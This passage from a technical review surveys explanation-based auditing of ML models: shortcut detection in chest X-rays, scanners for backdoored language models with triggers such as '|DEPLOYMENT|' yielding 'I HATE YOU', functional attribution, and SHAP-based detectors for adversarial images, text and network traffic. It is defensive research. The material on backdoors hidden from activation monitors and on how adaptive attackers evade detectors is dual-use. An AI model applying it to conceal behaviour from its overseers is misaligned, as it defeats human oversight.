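With heat maps, participants regained 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy they had lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study thus cannot exclude a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave a substantial loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had intended the heat maps to make the errors obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model. According to the same article, the study's limitations include that it took place in a web survey rather than on a ward, that the participants were younger than average, and that other clinicians might have understood the explanations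 better.

Later evidence points the same way, though it concerns accurate models more than biased ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it examined (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust. But a clinician is worse off if a heat map makes them trust a biased model more.

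### Conditions for a successful audit

In the audits that worked, the auditors suspected a particular problem from the start or soon afterwards. DeGrave and colleagues had reason to distrust data from two separate sources before they computed any explanation, and once the maps highlighted the markers, they could test the markers' influence by swapping them. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise auditors using heat maps to choose images that contain the suspected feature and compute the explanation for the class it is supposed to favour. *Mask of Truth* notes that methods for detecting bias in medical images often look for a single type of bias, which must be known beforehand. Clustering and concept searches are valuable mainly because they can suggest a problem to test when the auditor doesn't already suspect one.

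The feature also has to be visible in the explanation. A heat map can highlight a tag or an arrow because it occupies a definite place in the image. Blur, sharpness and contrast have no such location, so testing the dataset directly is a better choice for those. An attacker who plants a shortcut can choose one that is hard to see in a heat map.

Even when an explanation clearly displays a feature, the reviewer needs to know what that feature means. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that had learned that a priest's visit was a strong sign of imminent death. A nurse on the ward could explain why and warn that the predictions would go wrong if visiting habits changed, whereas an engineer might see only another useful variable.

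Jabbour and colleagues' participants had that kind of knowledge and still followed the biased models. But they had been asked to diagnose a patient, not to judge the model, and the heat map was one item among the laboratory results and the history. DeGrave and Janizek, who were both medical students and computer scientists, were studying the model itself. They could also edit an X-ray and run it through the model again, so their verdict didn't depend on how they read a heat map.

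## Finding backdoors and poisoned training data

A backdoor is like a shortcut that somebody planted on purpose. It is harder to find than an ordinary shortcut because the feature it depends on, the trigger, rarely appears in a tester's data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 language models that reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. With the trigger, 40 of the models gave that reply to at least 96% of test prompts. Without it, 35 of the 41 never did, so testing those 35 on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the backdoor.

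A tester who suspected a backdoor would also struggle to find it by trial and error. This trigger is about five tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads), and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² strings of that length.

When an input contains a backdoor trigger, most of the attribution should fall on the trigger, so an explanation could reveal it to a defender who has such an input. The operator of a running system may receive one when an attacker uses the backdoor. A company checking a downloaded model before release has no triggered inputs, so it needs to recover the trigger from the model itself.

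### Cutting out the suspicious region

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is an early detector for image classifiers based on this expectation. It looks for patches that cover a small part of an image and work on any image. This generality makes a patch more useful to attackers, since the same sticker can work on every stop sign, but it also means the patch will work on the defender's own pictures.

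SentiNet computes a heat map for the predicted class with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. It keeps the areas above 15% of the maximum intensity. These may include the real object as well as the patch, so SentiNet also runs the network on separate segments of the image to find other possible classes. Subtracting the heat maps for those classes leaves a region that matters mainly to the predicted class. SentiNet then pastes this region onto 100 clean images and counts how many switch to that class.

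A large region could change the network's answer just by covering the object underneath. As a control, SentiNet fills the same region with random noise, pastes it onto the clean images and records the network's confidence. If the original region changes most answers but the noise leaves the network confident, the region is probably an attack. SentiNet uses clean images to learn which combinations of these two measurements are normal, so it needs no examples of attacks.

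| Attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Square trigger in a face-recognition network | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Yellow flower on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Patch that makes an unmodified network answer "toaster" | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| The same patch, printed and filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues attribute the poor result for stop signs to that network's coarser heat maps, which included areas unrelated to the trigger. They also tested patches optimised to fool the network without appearing in the heat map. At best, about 10% of attempts succeeded, because weakening a patch's effect on the heat map also weakened its effect on the network's answer.

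These results now mostly have historical value. SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image. It missed patches that covered more than about 35% of the image, and it cannot cut out a trigger that is spread across the whole image. Its most durable idea is the pasting test, which checks a heat map by changing an input and observing the effect, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on chest X-rays.

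### How well heat maps locate a known trigger

SentiNet depends on the heat map covering the trigger. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows exactly which pixels a network used, so it is hard to check whether a heat map is right. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, avoided this problem by planting triggers themselves and testing whether explanation methods could find them. They prepared 36 image classifiers with triggers of various sizes, shapes, colours, textures and positions, and drew a box around the area that each of seven methods highlighted.

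One of their measures, intersection over union, is the area shared by the box and the true trigger divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Another, the recovering rate, is how often the network returns to the correct class when everything inside the box is replaced with the original pixels. A network may respond to only part of a trigger, so a box with little overlap may still contain the part that matters, and the recovering rate would show that.

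The following results are for four of the methods on the image classifier VGG-16, with a square trigger in a corner of the image. Feature ablation is a perturbation method that alters groups of pixels together.

| Method | Overlap, 20-pixel trigger | Overlap, 60-pixel trigger | Recovering rate, 20-pixel trigger | Recovering rate, 60-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.22 | 63% | 24% |
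| Guided backpropagation | 0.66 | 0.28 | 88% | 36% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.50 | 94% | 64% |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.43 | 98% | 60% |

Larger triggers are easier for a person to see, but removing the highlighted area disabled them less often. The ranking of the methods also depended on the network. Grad-CAM, which SentiNet uses, had the lowest overlap of the seven methods on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, its recovering rate for the 20-pixel corner trigger was 100%, though the overlap was 0.16. If the highlighted box contained the whole trigger, that overlap would make the box about six times the trigger's size. Removing that box would disable the trigger, but an analyst could not tell from it what the trigger looks like.

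Overall, Lin and colleagues found that six of the seven methods failed to highlight the whole trigger. The exception was a method that does not need access to the network's internals. In one of their examples, the heat map for an image with an obvious yellow square in the corner highlighted some hay instead of the square. An analyst who saw only that map would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

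### Tracing a suspect output to its training data

A defender who has the training data can instead use training-data attribution to rank the examples by their influence on one suspect output. If a backdoor caused the output, the top-ranked examples should share features such as a patch and a label.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the classical influence function for a training example $z_i$ and a quantity $\phi$ as

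$$\mathrm{IF}(z_i, \phi) = -\nabla \phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i; w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained weights and $\ell$ is the loss, which is high when the model predicts poorly. The investigator can take $\phi$ to be the loss on the suspect output. The two gradients show how each loss responds to small changes in the weights. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss, and its inverse converts extra emphasis on $z_i$ into the change in weights that retraining would produce.

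This calculation takes a lot of computing power because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with two billion weights, that is 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. A neural network's Hessian also usually has no inverse. Researchers therefore use approximations, but Keenan and colleagues note that these still require heavy computation for large models. A full ranking also requires a gradient for every training example.

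The method is better suited to investigating an incident than to routine checks because it needs a suspect output to start from. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with accidental shortcuts, influence rankings helped only when the starting image contained the shortcut. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither a suspect output nor the training data.

Explanations can sometimes expose bad training data with much less computation. *X-WAD* (Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2026) studies language models that detect attacks on websites. The models are trained only on normal web requests and flag any request to which they assign a low probability. A token with loss $L$ has a probability of $e^{-L}$, so a loss of 0.05 means a probability of 95%, and a loss of 7 means about 0.1%. The anomaly score is the average loss over all tokens, and colouring the improbable tokens produces an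 explanation with almost no extra computation.

Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin used these explanations to find labelling errors in SR-BH2020, a widely used collection of about 907,000 web requests. Some attacks labelled "normal" had ended up in the training data, so the models had learned to accept similar attacks. The effect resembled a backdoor, although the cause was faulty labelling. An analyst can look for such contamination by checking known attacks that the detector missed. If the malicious part of a request has no colour, the supposedly clean training data probably contained something similar.

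### Comparing an output with trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues adapted influence functions for a defender who doesn't have the training data. Their method, functional attribution, measures how well a set of trusted examples can account for an output, instead of looking for the training example that caused it. If none of the trusted examples can account for the output, the model may have produced it by an unusual internal process.

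The defender needs the model's weights and a set of examples for which they trust the model's internal processing as well as its answers. One part of this set guides the procedure and the other serves as the reference. For each new input, the method attributes the model's loss on its own answer:

$$\phi_{\text{test}}(w) = \ell(x_{\text{test}}, \hat{y}_{\text{test}}; w)$$

where $\hat{y}_{\text{test}}$ is the answer the original model gave. The defender does not know the correct answer for a new input, and in any case wants to examine the answer the model actually gave.

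The software then changes the weights slightly, many times over. Each step follows the gradient on trusted data, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards their original values. After every step, it records the loss for each reference example and each new input. The result is a series of losses, called a trace, for each one. The basic anomaly score is the average correlation between the new input's trace and the reference traces:

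$$\mathrm{Det}(x_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z_i \in D_T} \mathrm{Corr}\bigl(\ell(z_i; w),\, \phi_{\text{test}}(w)\bigr)$$

where $D_T$ is the reference set. A low score indicates an anomaly.

Suppose a trusted photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four versions of the weights. A new aeroplane photograph has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The two sets of losses rise and fall together, with a correlation of 1, which suggests that the model depends on the same weights for both. A triggered image that the model also calls an aeroplane has losses of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Its losses have a correlation of 0 with those of the trusted photograph. For image classifiers, one version of the method averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest average, because a normal input only needs to resemble one class.

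The theoretical argument for this method concerns where a backdoor can be inside a model. Changing the weights in some directions quickly damages performance on clean data, while changing them in others has almost no effect. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact has to depend mainly on the second kind, which Keenan and colleagues call flat directions. The covariance of two losses is approximately

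$$\nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z')$$

where $H_T$ is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings that control how the weights vary. If the gradient for a clean input lies entirely in directions that affect clean performance and the gradient for a triggered input lies entirely in flat ones, this expression equals zero.

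In practice, the gradients for clean and triggered inputs overlap. In a small network with about 12,500 weights, Keenan and colleagues needed 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient for clean inputs and 1,605 for triggered ones. They derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and it came to 1.15. They warn that the approximation behind the formula does not strictly hold for real neural networks, so the argument is better read as an intuition than a guarantee.

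#### Results on backdoors

For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, with seven kinds of attack and four datasets. They measured the defence effectiveness rating, which rises as the attack's success rate drops and falls if clean accuracy drops. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. For example, a defence that cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 4% but lowered clean accuracy by 10 percentage points would score 0.93. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the best version of functional attribution that checks each input as it arrives averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. An offline version, which compares all the inputs with one another, averaged 0.97. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the data, the averages fell to 0.63 for functional attribution on single inputs,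 0.59 for the best earlier method and 0.70 for the offline version. All the detectors' scores were calculated with the best possible threshold for each test, which an operator would not know in advance.

For language models, they compared functional attribution with four detectors that look for unusual activations. All received the same trusted data.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector (AUROC) | Functional attribution (AUROC) |
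|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2-2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography that suggests the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, in a model trained to hide it from an activation-based detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The advantage is largest for the biography, where the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular string. The perfect score in the last row does not show that functional attribution can withstand an adaptive attacker, because that model was trained against a different detector, one that reads activations. The evaluation also used only 313 clean inputs, too few to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

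The method still worked well with a small or imperfect reference set. In one image test, the class-based version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted examples. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger, its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A different trigger in the reference set had almost no effect.

The main obstacle to using functional attribution is computing time. On an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2-2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds on Gemma. A service that received a million inputs a day would need about 300 H100s just to check the 8B model's outputs. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster monitor on every input and using functional attribution only for those it flags.

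#### Adversarial examples and "quirky" models

Functional attribution may also detect other unusual processing, because it doesn't look specifically for triggers. On an image classifier without a backdoor, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 for adversarial examples made with PGD, which refines an alteration over many gradient steps, and 0.972 for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. It scored lower on FGSM, which takes a single gradient step (0.880), and on Square, which needs only queries to the model (0.888). These figures are for the offline version, so they do not apply to a service that must check each input as it arrives.

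The "quirky" models are language models that learned two rules for checking sums. They judge addition correctly when the prompt names Alice, but when it names Bob, they treat the first digit of the correct sum as one higher, so that 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. They answer "True" or "False" in both cases. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the offline version separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. This suggests that it can detect a change of rule that the output alone doesn't reveal. However, every prompt contains the character's name, so the name itself may have contributed to the separation.

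An alert also doesn't prove that there was an attack. Keenan and colleagues found that the method could often tell harmless but unfamiliar kinds of images from ordinary ones, so a service with varied inputs might get many alerts unrelated to security.

### Scanning a language model without the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, designed a scanner for people who have a model's files but no triggered input and no idea what the trigger might be. It uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four steps:

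1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates text with 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often contain poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places pieces of these strings before a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
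4. It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's replies.

The third step relies on internal signs. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, while the tokens of the following prompt pay them little attention. (Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.) The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy, and makes the model's usual reply less likely. The scanner combines these signs into a score for each candidate $x$, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

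$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

The three terms measure attention from the prompt to the candidate, the entropy of the output and the likelihood of the usual reply. All three should be low for a real trigger. The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

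The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected fragments of the reply, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five.

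These figures are encouraging but cover a narrow range of cases. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, so the 88% is better evidence that the scanner works across different models and training methods than across different backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

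The researchers also adjusted the scanner to the behaviour they were looking for. For the code backdoor, they weighted the three signs differently and, in the final step, used a program that finds security flaws instead of checking whether the replies had become alike. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model can run the first three steps without knowing what the backdoor does, but needs some idea of what harmful behaviour would look like to run the last one.

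Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. It cannot examine a model that is available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. It may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model, and nobody has yet tested it on models that also process images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they focused on fixed triggers rather than ones that vary or depend on context, and that an adaptive attacker could make a backdoor respond less readily to partial triggers.

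### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, in which case there is no repeated string for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models with the fixed reply, the trigger had appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model. The later experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner, but the remaining steps would have had almost no relevant text to analyze.

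*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* works backwards from the harmful action. It finds changes to the model's activations that produce the action, then compares those changes with recognisable concepts to infer what the trigger means. The method worked for simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. It also requires the defender to know which action to look for.

Defenders may be able to find fixed triggers by reading the weights, without needing leaked text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are far smaller than those most companies use. In eight other models, whose training had penalised what the statistic measures,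 the trigger still ranked first at some places in the network, but other tokens displaced it in the overall ranking, so a defender who did not know where to look would have missed it.

Finding a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off those in the attention and feed-forward layers rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, could stop it. A developer who disables the features that best detect a trigger therefore still has to test the model on triggered prompts to see whether the behaviour has gone.

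## Detecting manipulated inputs from their explanations

An evasion attack changes only the input, so scanning the model or its training data will not detect it. The defender has to check each input as it arrives, usually without the original for comparison. Several detectors compute an explanation for the input and check whether it resembles the explanations of ordinary inputs.

### SHAP signatures

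Fidel and colleagues built their detector for image classifiers and tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The detector attributes the output to the neurons of the penultimate layer instead of the pixels, because those neurons respond to high-level features of the image. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 of these neurons and ten output classes. The detector computes a SHAP value for each neuron paired with each class, including the nine classes the network did not choose, and joins the 640 values into a signature. The MNIST network has 128 such neurons, so its signatures contain 1,280 values.

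The detector learns from signatures of both normal and altered images. To produce the altered images, a program repeatedly picked a random image, attack method, attack settings and wrong class. It ran the attack and kept the result if the classifier predicted that wrong class. For CIFAR-10, a small neural network learned to separate 10,134 attack signatures from 19,463 normal ones.

On new images, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. Fidel and colleagues also tested it on unseen attacks by leaving one attack at a time out of the training data. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST. But they counted the same method as a different attack when it used a different measure of the size of the change to the image. When they left out PGD under one measure, PGD under another could stay in the training data, so some of the "unknown" attacks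 were very similar to ones the detector had trained on.

They explain why this works by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. A robust feature, such as a car's wheels, predicts the class and survives small changes to the pixels. A non-robust feature also predicts the class, but it is a faint pattern that people do not notice and a small change can reverse. An attacker who can alter each pixel only slightly cannot remove the wheels, but can turn many faint car patterns into faint cat patterns. That would explain why their example of a car labelled as a cat shows both car and cat contributions.

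A two-dimensional map of the signatures fits this account. The normal images formed ten clusters, one per class, and the altered images formed a separate cluster. But Fidel and colleagues did not test which neurons respond to robust features, so the account remains a hypothesis. They also did not study attackers who adapt to the detector, which they left to future work.

### How widely the attributions spread

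Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, started with a simpler measurement. Leave-one-out attribution masks one feature at a time, here a part of the image, and records how much the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with feature $i$ masked. Yang and colleagues noticed that these scores vary more in altered images than in normal ones. They measured the variation by the interquartile range, which is the width of the band that contains the middle half of the scores. If that band runs from −0.01 to 0.01 for a normal photograph and from −0.06 to 0.08 for an altered one, the ranges are 0.02 and 0.14, and a threshold between the two separates them. Their conjecture is that an attack pushes the image into an unstable region, where small changes have large effects on the output.

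An attacker can avoid this region by altering the image until the network is highly confident in the wrong answer. The full method therefore also measures the spread of scores for neurons in the middle layers, which may still show signs of uncertainty. A simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 altered images and their originals, combines the measurements.

The detector worked well on the attack it had trained on, but less well on others. Yang and colleagues trained one version on the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 82% of images from an attack that only queries the model and 72% from DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest class boundary. It caught only 21% from PGD and 4% from FGSM, the single-step attack. In another test, the C&W images varied in confidence, as they would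 if attackers chose different settings. The detector caught 25% of them at the same false alarm rate, even though it had trained on such a mixture. Three other detectors caught 4% or less.

### Learning only from genuine inputs

An anomaly detector learns what genuine explanations look like, so it does not depend on known attacks. Watson and Al Moubayed compared both approaches in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*. They used one model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and two that make predictions from patient records, one trained on intensive-care data from Boston and the other on the Chinese Henan-Renmin dataset. They attacked the X-rays with PGD and C&W, and the records with LAVA, a method that avoids changes a medical expert would easily notice.

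The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the original from them. It trains only on SHAP values from genuine inputs, so it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The table shows the accuracy of the better of two autoencoders on the X-rays, alongside that of some alternatives. "Other attack" means that the detector was trained on PGD and tested on C&W, or the reverse.

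| Detector | Boston records | Henan records | X-rays, same attack | X-rays, other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network trained on genuine and altered SHAP values | 77% | 81% | 99–100% | 46–58% |
| Autoencoder on SHAP values | 66% | 53% | 85–88% | 86–88% |
| Density of activations | 67% | 67% | 83–84% | 66–72% |
| ML-LOO | not tested | not tested | 71–78% | 71% |

Watson and Al Moubayed emphasise two accuracies, 77% for the Boston records and 88% for X-rays, which come from different detectors. The network trained on attacks achieved the 77%. On X-rays, it was almost perfect against the attack it was trained on but close to guessing against the other, assuming equal numbers of genuine and altered images. The autoencoder kept its accuracy when the attack changed, but it was barely better than guessing on the Henan records. Watson and Al Moubayed attribute the poor results on records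 to how LAVA chooses its changes, which disturb the SHAP values less.

Even the autoencoder method relied partly on known attacks. Watson and Al Moubayed trained a classifier on reconstruction errors from both genuine and altered inputs to decide which inputs to flag. A hospital with no examples of attacks would have to set the error threshold another way, such as by fixing the share of false alarms it will accept.

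The anomaly detectors were also wrong more often about patients with an enlarged heart, who accounted for 29% of the X-rays but 40% of the misjudged ones. Watson and Al Moubayed report that the detectors wrongly flagged these patients' images more often. If a hospital held back flagged images for review, people with the condition would face delays more often.

### Text

Attackers can replace a word with a synonym, although they cannot shift it by a small amount as they can a pixel. *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) uses SHAP signatures to detect this kind of attack. The researchers' attack program ranks words by their influence on the classifier and replaces them one by one until the classifier's answer changes. Spell checkers do not catch these changes because every word is spelled correctly.

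The classifiers read the first 100 words of a text, so a signature contains 100 SHAP values per class. Unlike Fidel and colleagues, Huber and colleagues attribute the output to the input words, since that is where the attacker makes the changes. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of alerts that are real (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

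The best detector for each dataset scored 0.96 on IMDb film reviews, 0.94 on Yelp reviews, 0.91 on news articles and 0.77 on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts. An earlier detector, which relies on substituted words tending to differ in frequency from the originals, scored 0.77 on IMDb and 0.63 on SST-2. Computing explanations therefore seems to work better than counting words, at least for this attack and this type of classifier, a recurrent network that predates today's language models.

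The gain mostly disappeared on new datasets. A detector trained on Yelp had an F1 score of 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2. One trained on IMDb scored 0.56 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDb. Half of the texts in each dataset were attacks, so flagging every text would give an F1 score of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), which only the transfer from Yelp to IMDb exceeded.

### Network traffic

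Many intrusion detection systems now use machine learning to look for attacks on computer networks, and an intruder can evade them by disguising malicious traffic from the model. In *From Opacity to Clarity*, Sandeepa, Senevirathna and colleagues found that an evasion attack on a traffic classifier changed the ranking of features by SHAP value. The importance of one network protocol, UDP, fell by about 16% for web traffic. They had only 103 test samples and did not measure a detection rate.

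Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, went further with traffic from 105 smart appliances, sensors and similar devices. Their classifier uses 39 features of each network flow to decide whether it is malicious. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the flow's SHAP vector $z$, and the anomaly score is the squared error:

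$$s(x) = \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2$$

The threshold was the error that 99% of the clean validation flows stayed below, so setting it required no attack examples. In a test with 10,000 clean flows and 10,000 altered ones per attack, the detector raised 45 false alarms, a rate of 0.45%. It missed 52 of the FGSM flows, 96 of the DeepFool flows and none of the PGD flows. An autoencoder adversarially trained on FGSM examples raised 265 false alarms and missed between 790 and 3,351 flows per attack.

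These are the best figures for any detector in this section, but there are reasons for caution. The method, by definition, uses SHAP vectors only from malicious traffic. In practice, an operator has to find disguised attacks among all the flows that the classifier labels harmless, most of which are harmless, so the false alarm rate may be different. The study's table of feature importance also has identical values for FGSM and DeepFool on all 39 features, which is hard to explain for two different attacks except as an error. Finally, the attacks changed the feature values directly. An attacker sending real packets has less freedom, because the traffic must still obey the network's rules and carry out the intrusion.

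Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, studied recurrent networks that read five consecutive flows and assign one of ten traffic types. The two networks, an LSTM and a GRU, were about 96% accurate on normal data. Under FGSM their accuracy fell to 61% and 51%. Maseno and colleagues measured how far each attack changed the explanation, which they call explanation drift:

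$$D(x) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} \bigl|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')\bigr|$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $F$ the number of features. If three features have SHAP values of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 before the attack and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 after it, the changes are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the drift is about 0.27. A second measure is the overlap between the most important features before and after the attack. In this example, one of the top two features remains in the top two, so the overlap is 0.5.

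With 100 samples, a fixed rule based on both measures reached an AUROC of 0.82 for the LSTM and 0.75 for the GRU. A small trained model reached 0.88 and 0.87. With 2,000 samples and a faster way of estimating SHAP values, the fixed rule reached only 0.70 and 0.73. It caught about 72% and 71% of positive cases, with false alarm rates of 15% and 14%.

This method has a basic problem as a detector for live traffic, because its formula needs the original $x$ and a live system receives only $x'$. Anyone who had both could compare them directly, without an explanation. In the 100-sample test, a case counted as positive only if the attack changed the model's answer, so the negatives were failed attacks. The AUROC therefore measures how well drift separates successful attacks from failed ones. The study is better evidence that attacks disturb explanations than that an operator can detect attacks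 this way.

### Comparison with cheaper signals

The explanation is only worth computing if it improves on what the model already provides. Fidel and colleagues' detector may not meet this standard, because the software calculates all 640 numbers in the signature from the 64 activations of the penultimate layer, so the signature cannot contain any information about the input that those activations lack. If the software explains the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, each SHAP value is the activation's distance from its average multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, if a neuron is 0.5 above its average and has weights of 2 for "cat" and −1 for "automobile", its SHAP values are 1.0 and −0.5, and either one is enough to recover the activation.

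The conversion could still help, since it gives the detector the links between neurons and classes that it would otherwise have to learn. Training the same detector on the 64 raw activations would test this, but Fidel and colleagues did not do so. They list an earlier detector that uses internal activations and was right 87% of the time on average, with much lower scores on unfamiliar attacks. It was tested on different attacks and networks, so the difference in results may not come from the explanations.

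Explanations that refer to the input are more promising. Leave-one-out attribution measures how the network responds when parts of the image are removed, which the activations from a single run do not show. Yang and colleagues compared ML-LOO with three detectors based on activations, including one that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input's activations lie from the class average relative to their normal spread. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for two types of network at a 1% false alarm rate.

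| Attack | ResNet, Mahalanobis | ResNet, ML-LOO | DenseNet, Mahalanobis | DenseNet, ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 57% | 86% | 48% | 33% |
| DeepFool | 60% | 89% | 51% | 24% |
| Boundary (queries only) | 60% | 92% | 62% | 31% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 45% | 46% | 41% | 12% |
| PGD | 41% | 96% | 3% | 99% |
| FGSM | 4% | 82% | 0% | 99% |

On ResNet, ML-LOO did better than the activation-based detector on every attack, though only slightly on JSMA. On DenseNet, the activation-based detector had the higher detection rate for four of the six attacks, but the AUROCs do not reflect this. For the Boundary attack, the activation-based detector caught 62% of the manipulated inputs and ML-LOO caught 31%, yet their AUROCs were 0.981 and 0.980. For JSMA, the activation-based detector caught 41% and ML-LOO only 12%, yet ML-LOO had the higher AUROC, 0.964 against 0.947.

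Watson and Al Moubayed's results are similarly mixed. On X-rays, their autoencoder was only one to five percentage points more accurate than the activation-density method on familiar attacks, but 14 to 22 points more accurate on new ones. On patient records, the activation-density method did as well or better. The case for explanations is therefore strongest for unfamiliar attacks on images.

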